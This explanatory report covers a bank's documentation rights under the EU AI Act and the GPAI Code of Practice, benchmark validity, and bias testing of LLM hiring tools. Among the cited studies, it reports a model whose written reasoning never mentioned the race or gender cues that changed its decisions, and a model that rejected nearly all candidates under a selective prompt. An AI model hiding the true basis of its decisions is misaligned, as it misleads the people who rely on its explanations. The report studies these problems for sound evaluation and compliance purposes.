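The bank can request information beyond what is in the Form. Under the transparency chapter, a company that has signed the Code must publish contact details for system providers who want additional information. It must answer their requests within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving them except in exceptional circumstances.

The bank must need the information it requests, both to comply with the Act and to gain a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations "relevant for its integration" into the bank's own system. This wording helps the bank because it ties the answer to a particular system. A question about how the model handles Greek CVs fits this wording well, while one about the cost of training does not.

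Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code fails to close the information gaps that the Act leaves open. They are right about the Form, but the promise to answer additional requests is stronger than their conclusion suggests. A signatory that makes this promise has agreed that a customer may need more than the standard documents, so it will find the narrow reading of Article 53 harder to defend.

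The supplier still has wide discretion under this promise. The promise is subject to the same protection for trade secrets and confidential business information as Article 53. The chapter doesn't say who decides whether a fact is necessary, and it doesn't require new tests. If the bank writes on 1 March to ask for error rates on Greek CVs, the supplier can reply on 14 March that it has not measured them. That reply would meet the deadline, and the bank would at least know that it must run the test itself.

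### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Euronews reported that Meta refused to sign because it believed the Code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025).

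Article 53 also binds companies that did not sign the Code of Practice, but they must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. A bank that builds on one of their models can still demand documents that give it a good understanding of the model, though it can't rely on the Form or the 14-day limit and would have to negotiate similar terms.

Nor does signing prove that a company complies. The Code itself describes adherence as less than conclusive evidence.

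### Open-source models

Some model providers have no duty to give the bank documentation. Article 53(2) exempts a provider from both files if the model has a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

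The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Suppose two models have the same open licence, but one was trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and the other with 3 × 10^25. Only the provider of the second model must give the bank a file, because the Act presumes that a model trained with that much computation has systemic risk.

Teichmann notes that the Act leaves unclear how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption. A test that is too easy could exempt powerful models from documentation, while one that is too strict could discourage useful open releases. The wording does suggest that some "open" models don't qualify. A licence that lets anyone download the weights but forbids certain uses probably does not allow free use as the Act requires.

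The bank can run and test its own copy of the smaller model, but Article 53 doesn't entitle it to demand an explanation from anyone. Some open developers voluntarily publish a lot of information, while others publish very little, as the scores below show.

### What customers find when they ask

OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, offers an online form for requesting model documentation but does not include the documentation itself. The form also takes copyright complaints. OpenAI promises to acknowledge and review submissions, but the page gives no deadline for a reply and does not mention the 14 days that OpenAI accepted when it signed the Code.

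The Form's instructions say that system providers should receive their part without having to ask, so making them apply for it seems at odds with the Code. But the transparency chapter also mentions system providers "requesting access" through published contact details, so OpenAI can reasonably say that it does what the chapter describes.

The page has a lot of advice on practices that the Act bans outright. Two of the examples could arise in hiring: inferring people's emotions in the workplace, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The page has no guidance on lawful high-risk uses such as ranking CVs or scoring borrowers, and it makes customers responsible for assessing their own legal duties. It links to OpenAI's system cards, which are reports on a model's safety and evaluation, but doesn't identify anything in them relevant to a high-risk use, so the bank's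 compliance team would have to read the cards and judge what applies.

The public training summaries are also of limited help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the company obtained private datasets from third parties such as database owners and data intermediaries. It names none of these third parties and describes the data as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The bank would have no way to tell whether those datasets include a collection of CVs.

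Suppliers send the Annex XII documents to customers under confidentiality rules, so outsiders can't easily compare them. A supplier might tell its customers much more than it publishes. Public evidence is therefore a better guide to a company's general openness than to what the bank would receive after signing a contract.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most thorough public comparison of what providers disclose is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford University. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each describing one thing a company could disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the company's flagship model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

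The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, and a person reviewed everything they found. The researchers then gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

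Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the scoring changed. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored some companies for the first time. But some of the decline comes from companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

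Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. Twelve indicators cover use and effects, including how much people use the model and for what, how long the company keeps users' data, which products and large companies rely on the model, and whether the company has assessed the model's benefits. This information would be useful to the bank. For example, if a supplier disclosed that many customers use its model to screen job applicants, the bank could reasonably expect the supplier to have received complaints about that use, and could ask for them.

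The findings on individual companies address other parts of the bank's request. Mistral makes clear that it does not provide information about its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. The reviewers in its *Anthropic Transparency Report* note that Anthropic trains on data from Claude users who opt in, but they find it unclear which products this covers. A bank that sends CVs through an API would want to know whether the API is included. Wan and colleagues also report that OpenAI disclosed enough about how long it keeps data and when it deletes them, but Anthropic did not.

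Companies that mainly sell to businesses were consistently more transparent, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Releasing open models was a less reliable sign of transparency. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged a score of 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies. More open companies may have been more willing to sign, so the difference does not show that the Code made them more open. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Index and the Code's transparency chapter, so the Index is not a fully independent test of the Code. The scores also predate the AI Office's power to enforce the duties on model providers, and disclosure may have improved since.

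Even if a provider earned a perfect score, the bank would still have work to do, because no indicator covers how often the model fails in a particular use such as hiring. One indicator covers documentation for responsible use, and several cover risk evaluations. Companies publish many evaluations of capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. They also found that no company adequately discloses how far its test questions overlap with its training data.

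### The bank's request, item by item

Suppose the bank's supplier has signed the Code, completed the Form and published a training summary. Counting only the standard documents, the bank gets a full answer to none of the 13 items in its request, a partial answer to seven and no answer to six:

| | Item | Status | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suitability for scoring job applicants | Partly answered | Intended or prohibited uses, in general terms |
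| 2 | Known faults and other customers' reports | Unanswered | No field in the Form |
| 3 | Tests for different treatment of groups | Unanswered | No test results; measures against bias in the data go to authorities |
| 4 | Languages, countries and years of the training data; public CV collections | Partly answered | Types of data, broad sources and processing; languages and regions go to authorities |
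| 5 | Design, training method and computing resources | Partly answered | A brief description of the architecture and a size range |
| 6 | A fixed version name and a list of what can change behind it | Partly answered | The names of public versions, but no guarantee that a name always means the same model |
| 7 | Retirement date and notice of replacement | Unanswered | No field in the Form |
| 8 | Reliability of the written justifications and signs of uncertainty | Unanswered | No field in the Form |
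| 9 | Recommended settings and variation in output | Partly answered | General instructions for integration, which may include settings |
| 10 | Protections against attacks, and known weaknesses | Unanswered | Nothing on security; checks on data sources go to authorities |
| 11 | Storage of CVs, access to them and training on them | Partly answered | Whether the training data included any user data, but nothing specific to the bank's CVs |
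| 12 | Access for large tests and permission to show the results | Unanswered | The means of access and type of licence, but no right to test at scale |
| 13 | A named contact and prompt notice of serious faults | Partly answered | Contact details for requests, but no promise to report faults |

An additional request under the Code could improve several of these answers. The bank has the strongest case for requesting items 2, 3, 8 and 10, because they concern the model's limitations and the bank needs them to meet specific requirements of the Act. It also has a good case for item 1, which the supplier could answer in a sentence. For items 7 and 12 and the second half of item 13, the bank needs a contract, because it is asking the supplier to commit to future conduct.

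## Why capability and benchmark reports do not settle a specific use

When the bank asks for test results, its supplier can most easily send what it has already published, such as a system card with benchmark scores. But the bank has to show that its own tool ranks job applicants acceptably, and even accurate scores on a different test support that conclusion only if several assumptions hold.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability report combines many benchmark results, and often experts' trials, into an account of what a model can do. Use-specific evidence comes from testing the model inside one product, with the instructions, documents and users that the product will have. The findings in this table are invented:

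| Evidence | Example of a finding | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Capability report | The model can summarise long documents in 30 languages | The task is probably within the model's reach |
| Benchmark score | The model answers 92% of a set of reading questions correctly | How the model compares with others on those questions |
| Use-specific evidence | The bank's tool misses a qualification in 4% of Greek CVs | How often the tool fails, and for whom |

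To conclude from the 92% score that a hiring tool will read CVs well enough, the bank must assume that the questions test the kind of reading CVs require, and that CVs resemble the test passages. It must also assume that the score holds for every group of applicants, and that its own software and recruiters don't change the result. Researchers have found each of these assumptions to be wrong in some setting.

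### Whether the test measures the intended quality

Researchers cannot measure reasoning or fairness directly, as they can measure height. They have to choose tasks that stand in for these qualities, and they can choose poorly. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality the test is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed whether language model benchmarks measure what they claim to, a property called construct validity. Keywords, a language model and 29 expert reviewers were used to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, which the experts then examined in detail. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used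 complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, which may be better or worse. Still, the missing statistics matter to a buyer. If one model scores 91% on 500 questions and another scores 92%, the five-question difference could be chance.

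A well-made benchmark supports a narrow claim. The reviewers consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics but less clearly valid for claims about logical reasoning. They add that models do much worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data.

Some benchmarks appear to measure the wrong thing. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings.

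One of the benchmarks was BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, a passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may just be reasoning badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to the rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. The bank asks for tests of different treatment by sex, age and ethnicity, and a supplier that replied with this score might mostly be telling the bank how well the model reasons.

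Desai and colleagues interpret the low agreement among bias benchmarks cautiously. "Bias" covers many things, and a test for stereotypes in stories could disagree with a test for unequal scores even though both are sound. In that case, the bank would need to know which kind of bias a test covers before it could use the result.

The bank also has to decide what its own score means. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long people will stay in a job. An employer might take a low prediction as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. Even accurate predictions do not measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers. The paper points out that Article 10(2)(d) of the AI Act covers assumptions about what data measure. If the bank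 tests its tool against past recruiters' ratings, it should therefore write down what it thinks those ratings measure.

### When the inputs differ from those in the test

A model can pass a good test of the quality that matters and then fail on slightly different material. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest example in hiring. Karvonen and Marks asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from Google and Mistral whether to interview candidates who were identical except for signals of race or gender, mainly names. The instructions always included one of four warnings against discrimination.

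The warnings worked in the simple version of the test, which followed earlier studies. The four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates that differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page, as a real employer's prompt might. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across all the conditions, differences by race or gender reached 12 points, and every bias that appeared favoured Black or female candidates.

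Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this condition the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The bank's prompt would probably name the bank and might well say how selective the job is.

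Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The study is limited as evidence about the bank's tool because the prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, the researchers compared only two racial groups, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. It shows that a model can appear unbiased in a simple test but show a gap between groups in a realistic one. The bank can't use it to determine how large that gap would be with its own prompt and applicants.

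Newer models look better, at least in simple tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no significant gap.

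However, the models in this test answered "yes" or "no" to a short prompt that gave the employer's name and location but, unlike the realistic experiment, did not describe its culture or tell them to be selective. That is closer to the conditions in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. It is an open question whether added context still produces large gaps in the models the bank could buy today.

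The audit also shows that a customer's view of a model can depend on which result the supplier reports. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap, but it favoured women over men by 5.8 points. If its maker had published only the result on race, the report would have been true, but a customer could easily have concluded that the model was fair.

### What an average hides

Most benchmark reports give one figure per test, averaged over all the questions. Suppose the bank's tool reads 95% of CVs with 95% accuracy, and the remaining 5%, which are in Greek, with 60% accuracy. The overall accuracy is:

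0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 90.25% + 3% = 93.25%

That looks like a small loss. For the bank's 20,000 applications a year, it means:

| CVs | Number | Accuracy | CVs misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other languages | 19,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Greek | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 93.25% | 1,350 |

Greek applicants send 5% of the CVs, but their CVs account for 30% of the errors, so the tool is eight times as likely to misread a Greek applicant's CV as anyone else's.

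The average hides this because a group affects it only in proportion to the group's size. If a group makes up a share *p* of all cases, and its accuracy is *d* points lower than everyone else's, it lowers overall accuracy by *p* × *d* points. Here that is 0.05 × 35, or 1.75 points. Even if the tool misread every Greek CV, overall accuracy would be 90.25%.

An average can also rise while the tool gets worse for some people. If the supplier releases a new version that reads Greek CVs with 45% accuracy and the others with 96%, overall accuracy rises to 93.45%. The supplier can then announce an improvement, even though the number of misread Greek CVs has risen from 400 to 550.

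If the supplier published results for each language, the bank could calculate an average for its own applicants. For a vacancy in Athens where 80% of the CVs are in Greek, the original figures give an expected accuracy of 67%. But suppliers can't anticipate every group that matters. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a Singapore study, found that CVs associated with Malay and Indian women were treated worst. Separate averages for ethnicity and gender could understate a disadvantage that falls mainly on women of particular ethnicities.

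### What the prompt, the safeguards and the user change

Suppliers usually test a model on its own, but applicants and patients are affected by a whole system, which includes the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those people affect the results. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors provided the correct answers.

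When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

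In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants then left it out of their answers. The models also sometimes gave very different replies to similar messages. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in almost the same way, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

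Standard tests did not predict any of this. The researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. A supplier therefore can't assume that simulated users, which are much cheaper, will show how real users fare.

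The participants used models that were available in 2024. Current models would do better on their own, but people might not get more out of them, and the evidence from doctors is mixed. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with results for 2026 models) reports a randomised study of 101 American physicians. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than they did with conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations that the model had made, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The model's help raised their accuracy overall but also led them to trust some of its wrong answers.

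Recruiters may be just as trusting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs using simulated AI that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. If the bank's recruiters behave like that, they will correct few of the tool's errors, even though they have the final say.

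The required answer format can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI's health assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) suspected that the cause was the exam-like format, in which the assistant had to pick a letter from A to D. They gave GPT-5.2 an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. It recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

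The format does not explain everything. Two Claude models got the asthma case right every time in both formats, but when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's exact prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for asthma in only 7 of 16 trials. They could not test the health assistant itself, and they used language models to write their main scenarios and judge the free-text answers. The finding about format still matters to the bank, because its tool also forces an answer into a fixed form when it asks for a number.

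Retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers, can improve results. In tests by Wu and colleagues, clinical tools that search medical sources made fewer harmful errors than general models. Adding an instruction to give complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, so even advice on prompts may not carry over from one product to another.

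Safeguards need testing in the same way. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese CVs, found that five models favoured women even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Deleting names is a stronger measure, but in the Singapore study 18 models still inferred ethnicity from language skills and gender from hobbies in anonymised CVs. Karvonen and Marks had more success by identifying and neutralising the patterns inside the model that represent race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every case. The bank could do this itself only with an open model.

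### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful for narrowing the choice of models. The bank can't realistically build and test its hiring tool with 40 models, but it can use public scores to rule out most of them in an afternoon. Companies do use scores this way. Punzi and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which closed models have outperformed open ones as one reason for the common preference for closed models.

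A model's general capability also gives a buyer some idea of how it will perform on untested tasks. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models in much the same order, agreeing about as closely as two reasoning benchmarks did. This makes reasoning hard to measure separately, but it helps a buyer, because a model that does well on many tests will probably read CVs better than one that does badly on all of them.

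This argument is stronger for average performance than for dependability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reliability has improved less than capability. Larger models generally coped better with changed conditions and were better at judging their own uncertainty, but they were often less consistent from one attempt to the next. If a model gets a task right nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A capability report may reasonably count the best of several attempts because it measures what the model can do, but an applicant usually gets only one attempt.

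A model's capability also indicates little about its fairness. In tests by Desai and colleagues, benchmarks for bias, refusal of harmful requests and other safety topics often gave conflicting results, so a good result on one was a poor predictor of results on the others.

A test designed for one field can narrow the gap considerably. Wu and colleagues built one that is far more informative for a hospital than an exam score. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so omitting a vital medical test lowers a model's score more than omitting a minor one. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors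 were omissions. Every model performed worse on the variants.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if doctors did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model. This comparison is fair because the alternative to an imperfect tool is rarely perfect. The same is true in hiring, where the field experiment on which Gao and colleagues based their study found that large American employers favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points. A tool with a smaller gap might treat applicants better than the recruiters it assists. But the AI Act's requirements would still apply to it, and the bank would need to measure the gap for both its tool and its recruiters to make this argument.

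Even after a very good test in the right field, the buyer has to check whether the results apply to its own use. The medical cases came from outpatient consultations at one American academic centre, and Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for hospital inpatients or simple visits. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs and a clear clinical definition, so a test against specialists' diagnoses has high construct validity and supports the claim that the software detects the disease in such photographs. But the claim that a particular clinic can rely on the software to decide whom to refer needs further evidence.

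### What a published score can support in the file

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write a "validity case" for any AI output it relies on. It would state the exact claim, the evidence for it and the limits on its use, as well as what will happen if the evidence turns out to be inadequate. The bank can treat published scores in this way when it writes its technical documentation:

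| Statement in the bank's file | Support from published scores |
|---|---|
| We chose this model over two others because it handles long documents better | Strong, if all three took the same test under the same conditions |
| The model has a known weakness in Greek | Strong, if a sound test found one |
| The model can probably extract qualifications from CVs | Moderate, and enough to justify testing it |
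| The model does not favour men or women when it judges applicants | Weak from a general bias score; moderate from a hiring test of the same version |
| The tool reads our applicants' CVs with 95% accuracy | None |
| Our recruiters notice when the tool is wrong | None |

The first statement belongs in the file, because Annex IV calls for the reasons behind key design choices. The bank needs its own tests to support the statements about the tool and the recruiters, because Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. A benchmark designed without the bank's system in mind doesn't supply those thresholds.

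Bad scores are more useful to the bank than good ones. If a published test shows that the model does poorly in Greek, the bank has a known risk to deal with under Article 9. A good score in Greek does not remove the risk, because the test may have used news articles, while the bank's applicants send two-column CVs.

The bank should record the exact model version and test settings for any evidence it cites. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the first of three successive OpenAI models favoured White-sounding names, the second favoured Black-sounding names, and the third showed no significant preference. A bank that bought the third model based on a test of the first would have prepared for a bias that the third did not significantly show.

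## What use-specific failure evidence contains

A supplier's warning that its model "may produce biased output" applies to every language model on the market. It gives a bank nothing to test because it leaves out who is at risk, what triggers the bias and how often it happens.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nearly all had a model card, and about three-quarters had some safety information. But this information was often a broad disclaimer that didn't describe a test method, an observed failure or the conditions that make the model less safe. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

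A failure mode is a recognisable way a model or system goes wrong under stated conditions. Use-specific failure evidence describes how, when, how often and how seriously the model or system goes wrong in one defined use and configuration. The bank needs a description precise enough for another team to reproduce the fault and decide what to do about it.

### A completed record

Suppose the bank hears that its model misreads dates in two-column CVs. It draws 400 CVs at random from last year's applications, lays each one out in one column and in two, and runs all 800 files through the hiring tool. The results here are invented:

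| Part of the record | What to write down | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | What goes wrong, in terms that someone can check | The tool takes a job's end date for its start date, so it undercounts the applicant's experience |
| Triggering conditions | What causes the failure, and similar cases where it is rare | Two-column PDFs; rare when the same CV has one column |
| Frequency | Failures, trials and uncertainty | Two columns: 48 of 400, or 12% (95% interval 9% to 16%). One column: 6 of 400, or 1.5% (0.7% to 3.2%) |
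| Severity, and who bears it | What happens to the people affected | 31 of the 48 applicants fell below the shortlist cut-off. With 3,000 two-column CVs a year, the tool would misread about 360 and cost about 230 people a place. Differences by age or nationality: not tested |
| Chance that a reviewer notices | Results of a trial with real reviewers | Recruiters caught 6 of 40 planted errors |
| Version and configuration | Model version, means of access, instructions, settings, other software, date | Model version of 15 September 2026, through the supplier's API; instructions version 14; temperature 0; PDF reader 3.2; tested 2 to 6 November 2026 |
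| Safeguards tried | What each one changed | Telling the model to check dates: 45 of 400 still wrong. Converting CVs to one column first: 9 of 400 wrong, or 2.25% (1.2% to 4.2%) |

With this evidence, the bank can convert every CV to one column, drop the useless instruction and estimate that about 70 CVs a year will still be misread. It can then decide whether that is acceptable or whether recruiters should check the dates themselves.

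The entry on configuration is long because many failures don't start in the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 problems that people reported when adapting or running open-source language models. Most came from deployment and configuration. A bank that uses an API would meet a different mix of problems, but it could easily blame the model for a fault in its own setup. For example, its PDF reader might read straight across both columns of a page and send the model jumbled text. The bank can check by pasting in the text in the right order. If the model then gets the dates right, the fault is in the bank's PDF reader and the supplier has nothing to fix.

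### What a clean test proves

Now suppose the bank tests 300 randomly chosen CVs for some other fault and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.

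| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound | Failures this would mean in 20,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 590 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 20 |

So 300 clean results are good evidence against 400 failures a year, but they are quite compatible with 100.

The bound also assumes that the test CVs resemble the ones the tool will receive. If 5% of applicants write in Greek, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 Greek CVs. If the tool makes no failures on those 15, the upper bound on its failure rate for Greek CVs is 18%, or about 180 of the 1,000 that arrive each year. To support the 1% claim for Greek CVs, the bank needs to test 300 of them and find no failures.

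Rare faults can easily slip through. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a fault with frequency *ε* is absent from a test of *m* cases but turns up at least once in *N* cases of real use:

(1 − *ε*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*]

If a fault affects one CV in 1,000, the bank has a 74% chance of missing it in a test of 300 CVs. The fault would then harm about 20 applicants in a year of 20,000 applications.

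Model providers have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. It proposes measuring how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, then using the queries with the highest probabilities to estimate the risk across far more queries. The forecasts worked for several kinds of dangerous behaviour, but they can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

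The bank can also test only CVs that it expects to cause failures, such as those with odd layouts or foreign qualifications. This finds more faults per CV tested, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the type of CV tested. To estimate the effect across all applicants, the bank has to multiply that rate by the share of applicants who submit such CVs, as in the record's calculation for its 3,000 two-column CVs.

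Comparing groups takes more data still. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of one group and 25% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs this many people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

With 1,000 Greek applicants a year, the bank would have to wait 15 months. To detect a gap half as large (30% against 27.5%), it would need more than 5,000 people per group. If a supplier tests 100 people per group and reports "no significant difference", the test was probably too small to detect one.

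### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test, in which two CVs differ only in a detail such as the name, needs far fewer cases than a comparison of separate applicants, because qualifications are the same within each pair. If the two versions get different decisions in 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap, compared with 2,500 separate applicants.

Only the pairs with different decisions reveal a gap. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo treated both candidates alike in all but 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 of those it chose only the candidate with a White-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with a Black-sounding name. The difference, 510 pairs, is the gap of 2.1 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

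χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this was no accident.

The choice of names matters because a model might react to one unusual name rather than to the group it suggests. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a test with 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. An Italian bank would need its own list. The bank should also test CVs with no name, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) does. In that study, a Gemini model scored one underqualified CV lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Comparing only the three groups could have missed this.

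A CV can suggest an applicant's gender or race through details other than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same but changed names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. For example, a woman might be "understanding" and a man "technical". Five models estimated a salary for each version, and all five gave men a higher average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

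That result left open whether the models were reacting to gender or to the adjectives. The researchers therefore took 300 of the CVs and varied gender and adjectives separately in tests of four models. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. Wording considered typically male raised the estimate in every case. A bank that tested only names would have missed much of the gap, and changing names and wording together would not have shown which caused it.

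The answer also depends on which output the bank examines. In the same study, the lists of recommended jobs barely favoured men for managerial roles, while the written justifications described women as warmer and less assertive, largely repeating the words the researchers had put in. Most recent models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured women when choosing whom to interview. The bank's tool produces a score and a justification, so the bank should test both.

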